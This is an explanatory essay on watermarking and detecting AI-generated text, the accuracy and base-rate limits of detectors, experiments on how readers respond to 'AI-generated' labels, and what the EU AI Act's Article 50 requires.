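The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what we expect by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually moves the count. In a passage of 200 tokens we expect 100 green ones, give or take about 7. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4. Unmarked text exceeds that by chance about three times in 100,000. Under the strict version, a run of 16 green tokens reaches the threshold.

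In a test of the gentler version of the watermark on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, the passages averaged about 160 green tokens and the detector found 98.4% of them. The passages it missed were mostly predictable, and often the model was repeating memorised text.

The formula treats every token as an independent coin toss, but repeated pairs of tokens aren't independent. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a person who writes ten pages about Barack Obama will produce many green tokens without a watermark. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once solves most of the problem.

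### Keeping the model's own odds

The green list alters the text slightly because it makes some words more likely than the model would have. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way to avoid this, in which the key changes only the source of the randomness and each word keeps the probability that the model gave it. Google, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic have since built on the same principle.

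Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, Meta's watermark, explain how Aaronson's method works. The key and the last few tokens give every candidate token a number R between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model assigns to a token, the software picks the token with the largest value of

R^(1/p)

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. Their scores are then 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.31, and 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, so "grey" is chosen. The key would assign different numbers after different words. Over all the numbers it could assign, "overcast" is chosen exactly 60% of the time.

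To test a text, the detector recomputes R for each token and adds up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text averages 1 per token, so an unmarked passage of 200 tokens scores about 200, and about one such passage in a hundred scores above 234. Marked text scores higher because the chosen tokens tend to have a high R.

That tendency disappears when only one word is likely to come next. The average R of a winning token is 1 ÷ (1 + p), where p is the token's probability. This gives 0.91 for a word with a probability of 10% and 0.67 for one with a probability of 50%. For a word that is certain, such as "Mathematica" after "Principia", the average is 0.5, the same as in text with no watermark. That word wins whatever number the key gives it, so the number is not evidence of a watermark.

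In Aaronson's method, the key and the prompt completely determine the output, so a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer, and the model can get stuck repeating itself. To address this, TextSeal switches at random between two keys, and Mistral's software draws one of several hidden sets of keys for each request.

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, keeps some randomness in the choice of each token by running a tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The software first draws several candidate tokens at random, according to the model's probabilities. It then uses the watermarking key and the last four tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. It compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher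 score, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with the winners, using fresh scores each round, until one is left, and the model writes that token.

A single round between two candidates shows why this doesn't change the odds. Suppose "overcast" has a 60% chance and "grey" 40%. There are four equally likely ways to give each word a score of 0 or 1. If only "grey" scores 1, "overcast" wins only when both candidates are "overcast", which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. If only "overcast" scores 1, it loses only when both candidates are "grey", so it wins 84% of the time. In the other two cases the scores tie, and it wins 60% of the time. The average of 36%, 84%, 60% and 60% is 60%, the same as its original chance.

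The winning word still has a score of 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% for unmarked text, and the detector checks the whole passage for that surplus. Google's researchers usually ran 30 rounds. Drawing the candidates one by one would take more than a billion for each token, so the software can calculate the effect on the probabilities directly. Each round leaves less randomness in the choice of word, so later rounds add less evidence than early ones.

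OpenAI's method, textGrain, dates from October 2026 and limits how much the key can affect the choice of words. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how it works. The key sorts the vocabulary into groups, much like the green and red lists, and gives each group a random score. The software then makes high-scoring groups more likely and low-scoring groups less likely, while keeping each word's original probability on average. The shift has to stay within a budget, which is a set share of the model's uncertainty at that step. An even choice between two words has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. If that share were one half, the key could shift the odds to at most about 89 to 11, and the word would still be chosen partly by chance. When the model is certain of the next word, the budget is zero and the key has no effect.

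This restraint seems to have a drawback, because Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's method in heavily edited text. Their results suggest that in a 10,000-token document where the model was about 90% sure of each word, Aaronson's mark would remain detectable with only about 3% of the tokens still marked, whereas textGrain's would need about 10%. These percentages are only a rough guide, since the theorems describe how the limits change as texts get longer. The budget itself may not be the cause, because the researchers constructed another method with the same budget that stays detectable in a case where textGrain doesn't.

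All these methods work only where several next words are plausible. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, so watermarks may get fainter as models improve. Computer code already offers very little choice of next word. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, had two open models solve programming problems with and without the published version of SynthID-Text. Between 25% and 31% of the watermarked programs were identical to the unwatermarked ones, character for character.

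### Does the mark spoil the text?

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, many users objected that it would make Claude's writing worse, particularly its code. The evidence on prose is reassuring. Google watermarked some of Gemini's answers and found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million responses. Google ran that test itself and published only the totals, but Nemecek and colleagues found something similar. They generated one marked and two unmarked answers to each question, and the marked answer differed from its unmarked counterpart no more than the two unmarked answers differed from each other.

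In one code test, 61.8% of one model's marked programs worked, compared with 61.4% of its unmarked ones. For the other model, the share fell from 63.8% without the mark to 60.7% with it. Anthropic has not disclosed Claude's settings, so Claude may behave differently from either model.

### How often do detectors find the mark?

The next table lists the published results. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. Testers set a target for this rate before measuring how many marked texts the detector finds.

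| Method and tester | Text | Tokens | False positive target | Marked texts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | News-style passages from a small model | 200 | 0.003% | 98.4% |
| textGrain (OpenAI) | Psychology | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain (OpenAI) | Psychology | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
| Keyrings (Mistral) | Output of its ML4 model | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |
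| SynthID-Text (Nemecek and colleagues) | Answers to open-ended questions | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text (Nemecek and colleagues) | Answers to open-ended questions | 400 | 1% | 56–59% |

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures and adds that detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics.

We can't rank the methods from this table, because the texts, models and targets all differ. The green list gets the best result partly because it can change the model's odds, and because a small model from 2022 has many uncertain choices where it can do so. The result for SynthID-Text may be too low, because Nemecek and colleagues used a detector that only averages the scores, while Google's package also includes one that learns from examples.

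Developers' own comparisons don't settle the ranking either. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the other approaches it tried, including SynthID-Text. Meta found that TextSeal beat SynthID-Text, and Mistral found that Keyrings beat SynthID-Text, textGrain and a newer TextSeal. Each company may be right about its own test, but there is no standard test. Mistral also ran its detector, TextOrca, on text marked by TextSeal and found more of the marks than TextSeal's official detector did, so how detectable a mark is depends partly on the detector used.

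textGrain's detector would miss about one in five emails of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Joan's memo is nearly seven times as long and should be much easier to detect if she sends it unchanged. But people edit drafts, and in OpenAI's tests, changing 25% of the words cut detection to 17%. The detector would usually miss a draft in which a colleague had rewritten every fourth word, even if she only wanted it to sound more like herself.

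Outsiders can't easily check any of this for the products people use, because they lack the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to check Claude in September 2026. The test asks a model to write a string of digits and then choose one of four words, such as four fruits, and repeats this with many sentences and strings. If the model has a green-list watermark or a similar one, a given string should tilt the choice in the same direction whatever the sentence. Desyatirikov ran ten versions of the test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked, and none detected a watermark.

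A null result like this doesn't show that the mark is absent. To avoid repetitive text, SynthID-Text skips the mark when the same few tokens have already occurred. Desyatirikov showed on an open model that if the software also counts the tokens in the user's prompt, the test itself switches the mark off at the point being tested. A redesigned test found a strong tilt in Fable and almost none in two Claude models that were presumably unmarked. But Desyatirikov judged the result inconclusive under rules set in advance, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and some strings more than others. An unmarked open model also showed a tilt about as large as Fable's. After Anthropic added watermarks to the two comparison models, one of them developed the same tilt with no refusals, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation.

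### Nine false flags or ten

Suppose a firm tests 1,000 short passages with a detector that finds 80% of a model's marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the model wrote 100 of the passages, the detector flags 80 of those and 9 of the other 900, so about 90% of its flags are right. If the model wrote only 10, the detector flags 8 of those and about 10 of the other 990, so fewer than half of its flags are right.

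A detector's flag is strong evidence in an office where everyone drafts with the same chatbot, and much weaker evidence in one where hardly anyone does. The detector is equally good in both offices, but the base rate, the share of passages the chatbot wrote, differs.

A lower false positive rate helps more than a higher detection rate. If 10 of 1,000 passages came from the model, a detector that found all ten but also flagged 1% of the others would be wrong in about half of its flags. At Mistral's target false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that finds 93% of marked passages would make about nine correct flags and one false one.

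A second sample also helps. Suppose each of the 1,000 passages comes from a different person, and the firm tests another passage from each. If the errors are independent, someone who did not use the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flagged twice, so we would expect about 0.1 false double flags among the 990 people who did not use it. About six of the ten people who used the model would be flagged twice. A firm that acted only on double flags would rarely accuse the wrong person, but it would miss about four of the ten.

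A detector finds only the marks made with its own key, and there is no shared detector, so a reader checking a text of unknown origin may have to try several companies' detectors. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, although not all of them make language models. Each additional detector raises the chance of a false positive. If a reader ran a wholly human memo through ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one flag would be about 10%. OpenAI cited the risk of false positives and missed marks when it opened its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations.

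### Signed records

Signed metadata uses cryptography instead of statistics. The signer's software reduces a file to a short digital fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and the file is unchanged. An unsigned file has practically no chance of carrying a valid signature by accident, so there is no equivalent of the nine false flags. The method also works on a file of any length, and readers don't need a secret key to check it. Anthropic attaches signed metadata to images and certain other files that Claude generates, and offers a free tool for checking it.

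Joan's memo would still lose its record as soon as she pasted it into an email. OpenAI warns that a file can also lose its record when people upload it, download it, convert it to another format or take a screenshot of it.

Signed metadata suits text that people share as a finished file, such as a consultant's report to a client. The report may also contain watermarked text, and Nemecek and colleagues note that the watermark and the metadata can contradict each other after someone edits the file.

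A company could instead keep a copy of everything its model writes and compare new texts with those copies. Dathathri and colleagues note that this would be a large task, require cooperation and reduce privacy. Joan might be glad to know that her memo was authentic and still dislike a permanent archive of her firm's purchasing questions.

### Judging by style

Pangram and similar commercial AI detectors judge a text by its style. According to Nemecek and colleagues, some style-based detectors learn from collections of human and machine writing, while others use a language model to measure how predictable the text is. Because these detectors don't need a key, they can in principle recognise text from any model, including one that doesn't watermark its output.

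Detectors trained to distinguish human from machine writing have an uneven record. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. A year later, Dathathri and colleagues described such detectors as inconsistent, with particularly poor results on text unlike their training data. They also warned that the difference between human and machine writing may shrink as models improve, so vendors have to keep retraining their detectors. These criticisms concern detectors from 2024 and earlier, and current ones may do better.

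Some detectors also wrongly flag people who write in a second language more often than native speakers. Nemecek and colleagues explain that these detectors treat predictable text as machine-like, and writers with smaller vocabularies produce more predictable text. A low overall false positive rate can hide this difference. Suppose 1,000 people each write a memo without AI, and 100 of them are writing in a second language. If a detector flags 0.5% of the native speakers and 5.5% of the others, its overall false positive rate is 1%, but the second-language writers are eleven times as likely as the native speakers to be wrongly flagged.

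A second sample doesn't help much either if the detector judges style. It may flag the same person again and again, because she writes each memo in the same style. A watermark detector's mistakes are mostly due to chance, so someone whose first memo was falsely flagged will probably be cleared by the next one. An investigator who treats five flags from a style-based detector as five separate pieces of evidence is making the same mistake as the director who counted two buyers separately when both had asked the same chatbot.

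Detection errors matter less when nobody acts on a single result. The study of submissions to *Organization Science* used a style-based detector to sort 4,715 abstracts into groups. A few misplaced abstracts would hardly change a group's average, but a consistent bias could. Editors rejected teams from non-English-speaking countries more often, so if the detector gave higher AI scores to prose those teams had written themselves, it would exaggerate the link between AI use and rejection.

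Most readers cannot replace the software. Suppose a reader judges both generated and human memos correctly 52% of the time, the best average in the experiments mentioned earlier. If she reads 1,000 memos, 100 of them generated, she will correctly suspect 52 and wrongly suspect 432. About 11% of the memos she suspects are generated, compared with 10% of all the memos. People who write with language models every day do much better, and might reasonably trust their suspicions enough to ask about a text's origin.

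### What a result shows

A watermark shows at best that a particular company's model probably helped produce the text. Because of this uncertainty, Google's detector can return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "unwatermarked".

A watermark score doesn't show how much of a document the model wrote. Suppose the passage with 130 green tokens out of 200 sits inside a report of 1,000 tokens, and a person wrote the other 800, of which 400 happen to be green. The report then has 530 green tokens instead of the expected 500, so z is only 1.9, well below the threshold. A report that the model wrote entirely and someone then edited heavily could get the same score. TextSeal searches a document for separate marked stretches, and Sander and colleagues found that it could still locate marked text surrounded by ten times as much other text. Knowing which paragraph is marked is more useful to a reader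 than a single result for the whole document.

A positive result also doesn't show whether the text is true, since a model picks its words the same way when it guesses a birthday as when it gets one right. Nor does it identify the person responsible for the text. Anthropic states that its mark contains nothing about the user or the organisation, and OpenAI's detector doesn't identify users, though Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify such assurances. A company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text to its source by seeing which key matched, with no visible change to the text. Even if the company traced the memo to Joan's account, this would not show whether she had checked it or had meant to vouch for it.

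A missing mark proves even less. The passage may be short or edited, or it may come from another company's model or one released before its developer introduced watermarks. In October 2026 OpenAI planned to mark ChatGPT's text for users in the EU over the following weeks and had no plans to do so by default elsewhere, so a memo drafted with ChatGPT in Ohio would probably carry no mark. Brookings adds that watermarking depends on developers' cooperation, which is hard to secure for open models that anyone can run. People can also deliberately remove or forge marks.

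A negative result may be only weak evidence that the model did not write a passage. In the earlier example, the model wrote 100 of the 1,000 passages. If the writers changed a quarter of the words, the detector would find only 17% of the marked passages. It would miss 83 of the model's passages and correctly clear 891 of the other 900. The chance that the model wrote a given passage would be 10% before the test and still 8.5% after a negative result.

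## What do readers do when a text is labelled as AI-generated?

If Joan's memo ended with the line "Drafted with AI", the director would learn something he can't reliably learn from a detector. Whether that helps him depends on what he then does with the memo. In the earlier example, with $300 at risk, trusting the memo is worth $20 on average, checking it is worth $70 and ignoring it is worth nothing. If he would otherwise have trusted the memo, the firm gains $50 when the label prompts him to check it and loses $20 when the label prompts him to ignore it. With $1,000 at risk, trusting the memo would cost the firm $120 on average, so ignoring it would save that amount.

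When an experiment finds that people trust labelled text less, we can't yet say whether the label helped them. Most experiments on labels measure only trust. Some measure discernment, which is how much more readers believe true statements than false ones. Very few measure whether readers check what they read.

### How accurate the text seems

In an early experiment, published in 2024, Altay and Gilardi put an "AI-generated" label on news headlines. People rated the labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them. It made no difference whether the headline was true or false, or whether a person or a model had written it. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) attributes this to the label's lack of detail, which led readers to assume that no human had been involved.

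*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults. In mid-2024, they saw an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like the BBC News website. For half of them, the article ended with an icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated the article's accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than the other readers did. They were also slightly less interested in learning more about the policy (by 0.10 points on a four-point scale). The two groups hardly differed in their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation online.

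A drop of 0.16 points is about 4% of the scale. If the director's confidence in the memo fell by the same proportion, from 80% to 76%, he would still be above the 75% threshold where trusting it beats ignoring it. A label with such a small effect would change the decisions only of people who were already close to that threshold.

The effect may also have shrunk since then. Wang and colleagues gave half of their readers a short introduction to generative AI before the article, expecting this to make the label more damaging, but it did the opposite. Their results imply that the label lowered the article's score by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the introduction and about 0.08 among those who had. Of their readers, 53% said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or that they weren't sure. Some of the penalty probably came from surprise, and fewer people would be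 surprised now.

Labels affect trust in health advice too. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 142 people, nine in ten of them under 35, to read six answers each to health questions, such as what to do for burns. Some participants read answers by health professionals and others read answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The researchers labelled each answer as written by human professionals or by AI, regardless of who had written it. Trust averaged 4.04 out of 5 with the human label and 3.82 with the AI label. The real author made less difference, with GPT-4's answers averaging 3.97 and the professionals' 3.89.

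Every answer had one label or the other, so we can't tell whether the word "AI" lowered trust or the words "human professionals" raised it. Two researchers had reviewed GPT-4's answers and kept only those they both approved, so people who marked down its labelled answers were marking down sound advice. The experiment included no bad advice that a label might have helped them reject.

### Telling true statements from false ones

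A label could improve discernment if it made people read more carefully, and so notice more errors and believe false statements less. If it only made them warier of everything, their belief in true and false statements would fall by about the same amount. Altay and Gilardi's readers seem to have reacted this way.

For *Visible sources and invisible risks* (2026), Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo, between March and May 2024. ChatGPT had written all the posts, four from expert articles debunking rumours and four from the rumours themselves. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Readers knew that some of the posts were wrong, and rated how credible each one was from 1 to 5.

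The label lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by 0.71. Readers rated correct posts 0.84 points higher than false ones without the label, but with it they could no longer tell the two apart and rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

Lin and Zhang think that people associate machines with objectivity, which makes false facts seem more accurate, and with coldness, which makes a good explanation seem worse. They add that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in the West. Some of their data fit this account. For the posts about food, the label raised the credibility of false claims by 1.42 points among readers with relatively few negative feelings about AI, and by 0.69 among those with more. But the experiment didn't test what readers were thinking, and it used only four false posts,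 which the researchers had chosen because an earlier group found them fairly unconvincing. The ratings therefore had more room to rise than to fall. The effect is large for one line of red text, and the experiment needs repeating with other posts and with readers in other countries before anyone relies on it.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. They asked 81 people to rate three short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were accurate, and others contained invented details such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. One summary had nothing added, one had a banner disclosing that AI had made it, and one displayed the evidence behind it, such as "5/5 Claims Verified" and a list of sources.

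| What came with the summary | False summaries | Rating | True summaries | Rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Silk, matcha | 6.28 | Quantum computing | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI banner | Quantum computing | 5.04 | Silk, matcha | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence display | Matcha | 3.93 | Silk, quantum computing | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The apparent improvement in discernment of about two points with the banner could be due to the topics, which differed in each row. The only true summary without the banner was about quantum computing, as was the only false one with it. Suppose people rate any text about quantum computing 1.1 points lower than one about silk or matcha, perhaps because it is harder to follow. Then, after adjusting for topic, people would have rated true summaries about 0.6 points higher than false ones with or without the banner, and the banner would only have lowered every rating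 by about 0.2. This explanation fits the first two rows perfectly, so we can't conclude that the banner helped anyone.

A difference of that size is much too small to explain the gap for the evidence display. However, the display in this experiment was always right, because the researchers set it by hand. They also built a program to calculate such a score automatically and tested it on 200 generated answers. It ranked a correct answer above a false one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

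Li and Yang (2024) tested labels on accurate and inaccurate health articles and found no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought the articles were. Of these four experiments on text, one found that labels damaged discernment, one seemed to find an improvement that the choice of topics could explain, and two found no sign that labels helped. An origin label probably doesn't do much for discernment. This isn't surprising, because such a label "supplies a category" rather than evidence about the item (*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, 2026).

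### The texts that have no label

Labels can also change how people read unlabelled texts. Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false news stories carried warnings, people became more likely to believe stories without them, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked those and found nothing wrong. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to the same paper on face evaluation, it persists even when participants are told how the labelling works.

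The best test of this effect with AI labels used images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people news posts with true or false claims, each with an image that was either AI-generated or made by a person. As lawmakers hope, labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with a labelled AI-generated image. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled ones. People seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it described only the image.

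Labelling a few false claims can increase belief in false claims overall if it makes people slightly more likely to believe the many without labels. Suppose a label lowers belief in a false claim by 10 percentage points, while belief in each unlabelled false claim rises by 2. If 10 out of 100 false claims are labelled, those 10 lose 100 points in total and the other 90 gain 180, so overall belief rises. With these numbers, labels reduce overall belief in false claims only if more than one in six is labelled.

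Many AI-generated items have no label. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which researchers uploaded material with standard signals of AI origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only 61% of it. At that rate, if 50 of 100 posts were AI-generated, about 70 posts would have no label, and about 20 of those 70 would be AI-generated. The unlabelled share is probably higher for text, because text loses its signed metadata when it is copied.

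Lin and Zhang's readers saw labelled and unlabelled posts side by side and believed unlabelled false posts less than labelled ones, the reverse of the implied truth effect. The effect may not apply to text in the same way, or it may depend on what people already think of AI. Finding out would require repeating the image experiment with written claims.

Readers' expectations about the other texts also matter. The Replicant Effect appears only when readers expect a mixture of human and AI texts. Jakesch and colleagues found it in Airbnb host profiles that people had written, so the label alone must have caused it. If every text in an office carried the label "Drafted with AI", the label might not harm anyone's reputation, but the director also couldn't use it to decide which memos to check.

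### Changing people's minds

A reader may think poorly of a text and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured persuasion directly. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and asked again after each participant had read a message in favour of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told some participants that the writer was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing.

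Most readers believed the labels. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% thought a model had written the message. Among readers who saw no label, 31% thought so, 39% credited a person and the rest weren't sure. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the AI label made almost no difference. Readers who saw it moved 0.11 points more than readers who saw no label, with a margin of error from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. If the label weakened the messages at all, it probably removed less than a fifth of their effect. Readers who saw it were also just as likely to think the message accurate and to want to share it. Older people were a partial exception, moving about three points less when they thought the writer was an AI than when they thought it was a human expert.

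The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which may explain why their source mattered so little, since readers can weigh reasons regardless of who offers them. The researchers also chose policies on which few people have firm views, so that opinions could change easily and any effect of the label would be easier to see.

Older experiments seem to contradict this result. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people found arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages less if they thought the messages came from an AI rather than a health authority. But these experiments asked people to rate the messages, and Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that such ratings don't necessarily match how much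 a political message changes people's views. Similarly, in a third experiment from the survey, participants who learned that some advice came from an AI thought its source less competent, but they were just as willing to use the advice or share it.

Readers in Wang and colleagues' study also thought the labelled article was less accurate, but they supported the policy just as much. So a label on Joan's memo might lower the director's opinion of the memo without making him less keen on Ardley.

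That would be harmless if the memo's reasons were good. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected factual errors in their messages by hand, so they couldn't test whether a label protects people from bad reasons. An experiment by Spearing and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt that it does. Warnings about AI's fallibility made people trust the system less in general, but didn't stop them relying on particular misleading articles.

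### What readers think of the writer

Labels rarely change people's views on a policy, but they change how people see the writer. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. According to LeeYouk, trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People with a favourable view of AI reacted less strongly.

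Writers therefore gain by hiding their use of AI if they are unlikely to be found out. Suppose the director's trust in Joan would fall by 2 points if she told him about the chatbot and by 10 if he discovered it himself. If she cares only about his trust, she does better to say nothing whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. With OpenAI's watermark detector, the chance falls below 20% once a writer has changed a quarter of the words. Most writers who hide their use of AI then keep the trust that honest writers lose by disclosing it.

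Readers trust a writer less when told that AI helped with the text, and how much less depends on what the text is for. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan each read four texts and rated their fictional writers. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences, and asked for the ratings again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts. The higher the announced share, the more the ratings fell on every measure, including trustworthiness, competence and likability.

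Using AI hurt readers' opinions of writers most in personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital. On seven-point scales, the writers of these messages lost about a third of a point more for trustworthiness, and about half a point more for likability, than the writers of descriptive texts such as a tutorial or an encyclopedia entry. They lost less for competence, perhaps because people don't read personal messages to judge the writer's ability.

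Readers' comments also differed by type of text. In 82 comments, readers objected that AI was out of place in that kind of text, and 29 of these were about personal messages but only 4 about descriptive texts. In another 144, readers questioned the writer's knowledge or credibility, and 39 of these were about descriptive texts and 7 about personal messages. One reader thought AI was an effective way to get specialised information, but couldn't trust a writer who might not have verified it. So readers who learned that AI had helped with a letter missed the sincerity, while those who learned this about a factual text worried that nobody had checked it. Both reactions are sensible, because a tutorial that works is useful even if AI helped write it, but an apology has little value unless the writer means it.

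Asking people the same questions before and after the disclosure can suggest to them that they should change their answers, so the overall drop may be too large. The comparison between kinds of text is more reliable because the procedure was the same for all of them. Readers who knew more about AI were more forgiving. Some readers who learned that a text contained no AI thought better of its writer. If a label reading "written by a person" has the same effect, people will be tempted to use it falsely.

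### Wording, detail and checking

A label's wording affects how readers understand and respond to it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that, in an earlier study by Epstein and colleagues, people understood "AI Generated" correctly but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to imply an intent to mislead. LeeYouk describes a related experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues on misleading posts with AI-generated images. Labels about how a post was made and labels about its potential to mislead both reduced belief in the post, but a label that mentioned only AI did little to reduce people's desire to engage with it. Warnings about harm discouraged sharing more.

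Toff and Simon found that people considered news articles less trustworthy when a label credited them to AI, even though they didn't consider them less accurate or fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced this loss of trust, perhaps because it reassured readers that the articles had some basis, or that they could check the sources.

Few experiments record whether people look things up. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of news readers that did. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite news articles, some lightly and others heavily. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. In two later sessions, one group saw a single line about the use of AI, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", and the other saw a paragraph that also described the AI's tasks, mentioned that a human had reviewed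 the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source, and after each session they decided whether to subscribe to the fictional news outlet.

| Disclosure | Articles whose source people checked | Sessions after which people would subscribe | Trust in the outlet (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 50% | 9.9 |
| One line | 42% | 44% | 10.3 |
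| Paragraph | 46% | 28% | 9.9 |

Both kinds of disclosure led to more checking, and the longer one also made people less willing to subscribe. The longer disclosure lowered trust in individual articles too, but only in those about lifestyle topics. Even so, about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it because it was more open. Newspapers that give readers the disclosure they ask for might therefore lose subscribers.

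The study's final analysis included only 34 people, and the increase in checking might not be due to the labels. Everyone read the articles without disclosure first, so they may have checked more later because they had got used to the tokens. Eight participants said they spent a token because it was the last article. Asked why they had checked a source, 22 mentioned interest in the topic and 19 mentioned trust. Checking was also very easy, since a token revealed only the name of the news organisation and the headline of the original article. These would show a reader where the story came from, but not whether the AI had got it right.

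Still, the experiment suggests that the same label can make some readers check a text and others reject it. Suppose 100 directors would all have trusted Joan's memo without a label, and that they respond to labels as these readers did. A one-line label makes 11 of them check the memo and 6 discard it, so their firms gain a total of 11 × $50 − 6 × $20 = $430. The longer label makes 15 check and 22 discard, for a gain of 15 × $50 − 22 × $20 = $310. Declining a subscription is not the same as discarding a memo, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. But a label that lowers trust can still be useful, and we can't judge one without knowing how many people it prompted to check.

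People also have to notice the label. Prajod and colleagues told 40 participants to read the disclosure before each article. Six said they had missed or skipped it in at least one session, and the researchers excluded them from the results. Several others predicted that readers would skip a long disclosure, and some compared it to the cookie notices that people accept without reading. Most of the other experiments showed people a label once or a few times, in a survey they had agreed to take. A director who had seen "Drafted with AI" under every memo for a year might no longer notice it, or might have learned which memos to follow up with a phone call.

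None of the people in these experiments lost anything by believing a false text. Kim and colleagues' study of the fictional assistant Theta, which recorded who opened the sources, would be a good model for a better test. Half of the readers would see labels, though some labels would be missing or wrong, and everyone would make the same kind of decision many times with their own money at stake. The researchers could then compare how much money each group made and measure how much of the difference came from readers who opened the sources.

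## What does the law require, and does it follow how text is used?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, contains two rules about generated text. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must mark what their systems generate so that software can recognise it. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems professionally, must disclose that a text is generated if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Deployers are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024) examine this exception closely in *AI-generated journalism*.

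The marking rule depends on a text's origin. If Joan's firm is in Antwerp, the company behind her chatbot must mark the hinge memo just as it would mark a short story. The disclosure rule depends on how the text is used. Joan's firm can circulate the memo without a label, because a memo to one director doesn't inform the public. But if the city council uses the same chatbot to write a web page on whether the tap water is safe to drink, it must label the page unless an official reviews it and the council takes editorial responsibility.

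This exception makes sense if readers treat the page as testimony. A council that takes responsibility for a generated page has to answer for it, much as it would for a page that an official had typed. But the rule depends on the publisher's purpose, and readers' purposes can be quite different. The director might lose $1,000 by relying on an unlabelled memo, while someone reading about tap water may only be curious. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) points out that novels and marketing copy written by AI need no label either. That hardly matters for a novel, but marketing copy is supposed to make people buy things, and Ardley's brochure could be entirely AI-generated without Joan knowing.

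The starting date also works differently for text. The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, and the law firm Reed Smith explains that a deepfake image needs a label only if someone generated it on or after 2 August. For text on matters of public interest, the date of publication counts instead. An article that a model wrote in June therefore needs a label if a website publishes it in September with no editor involved.

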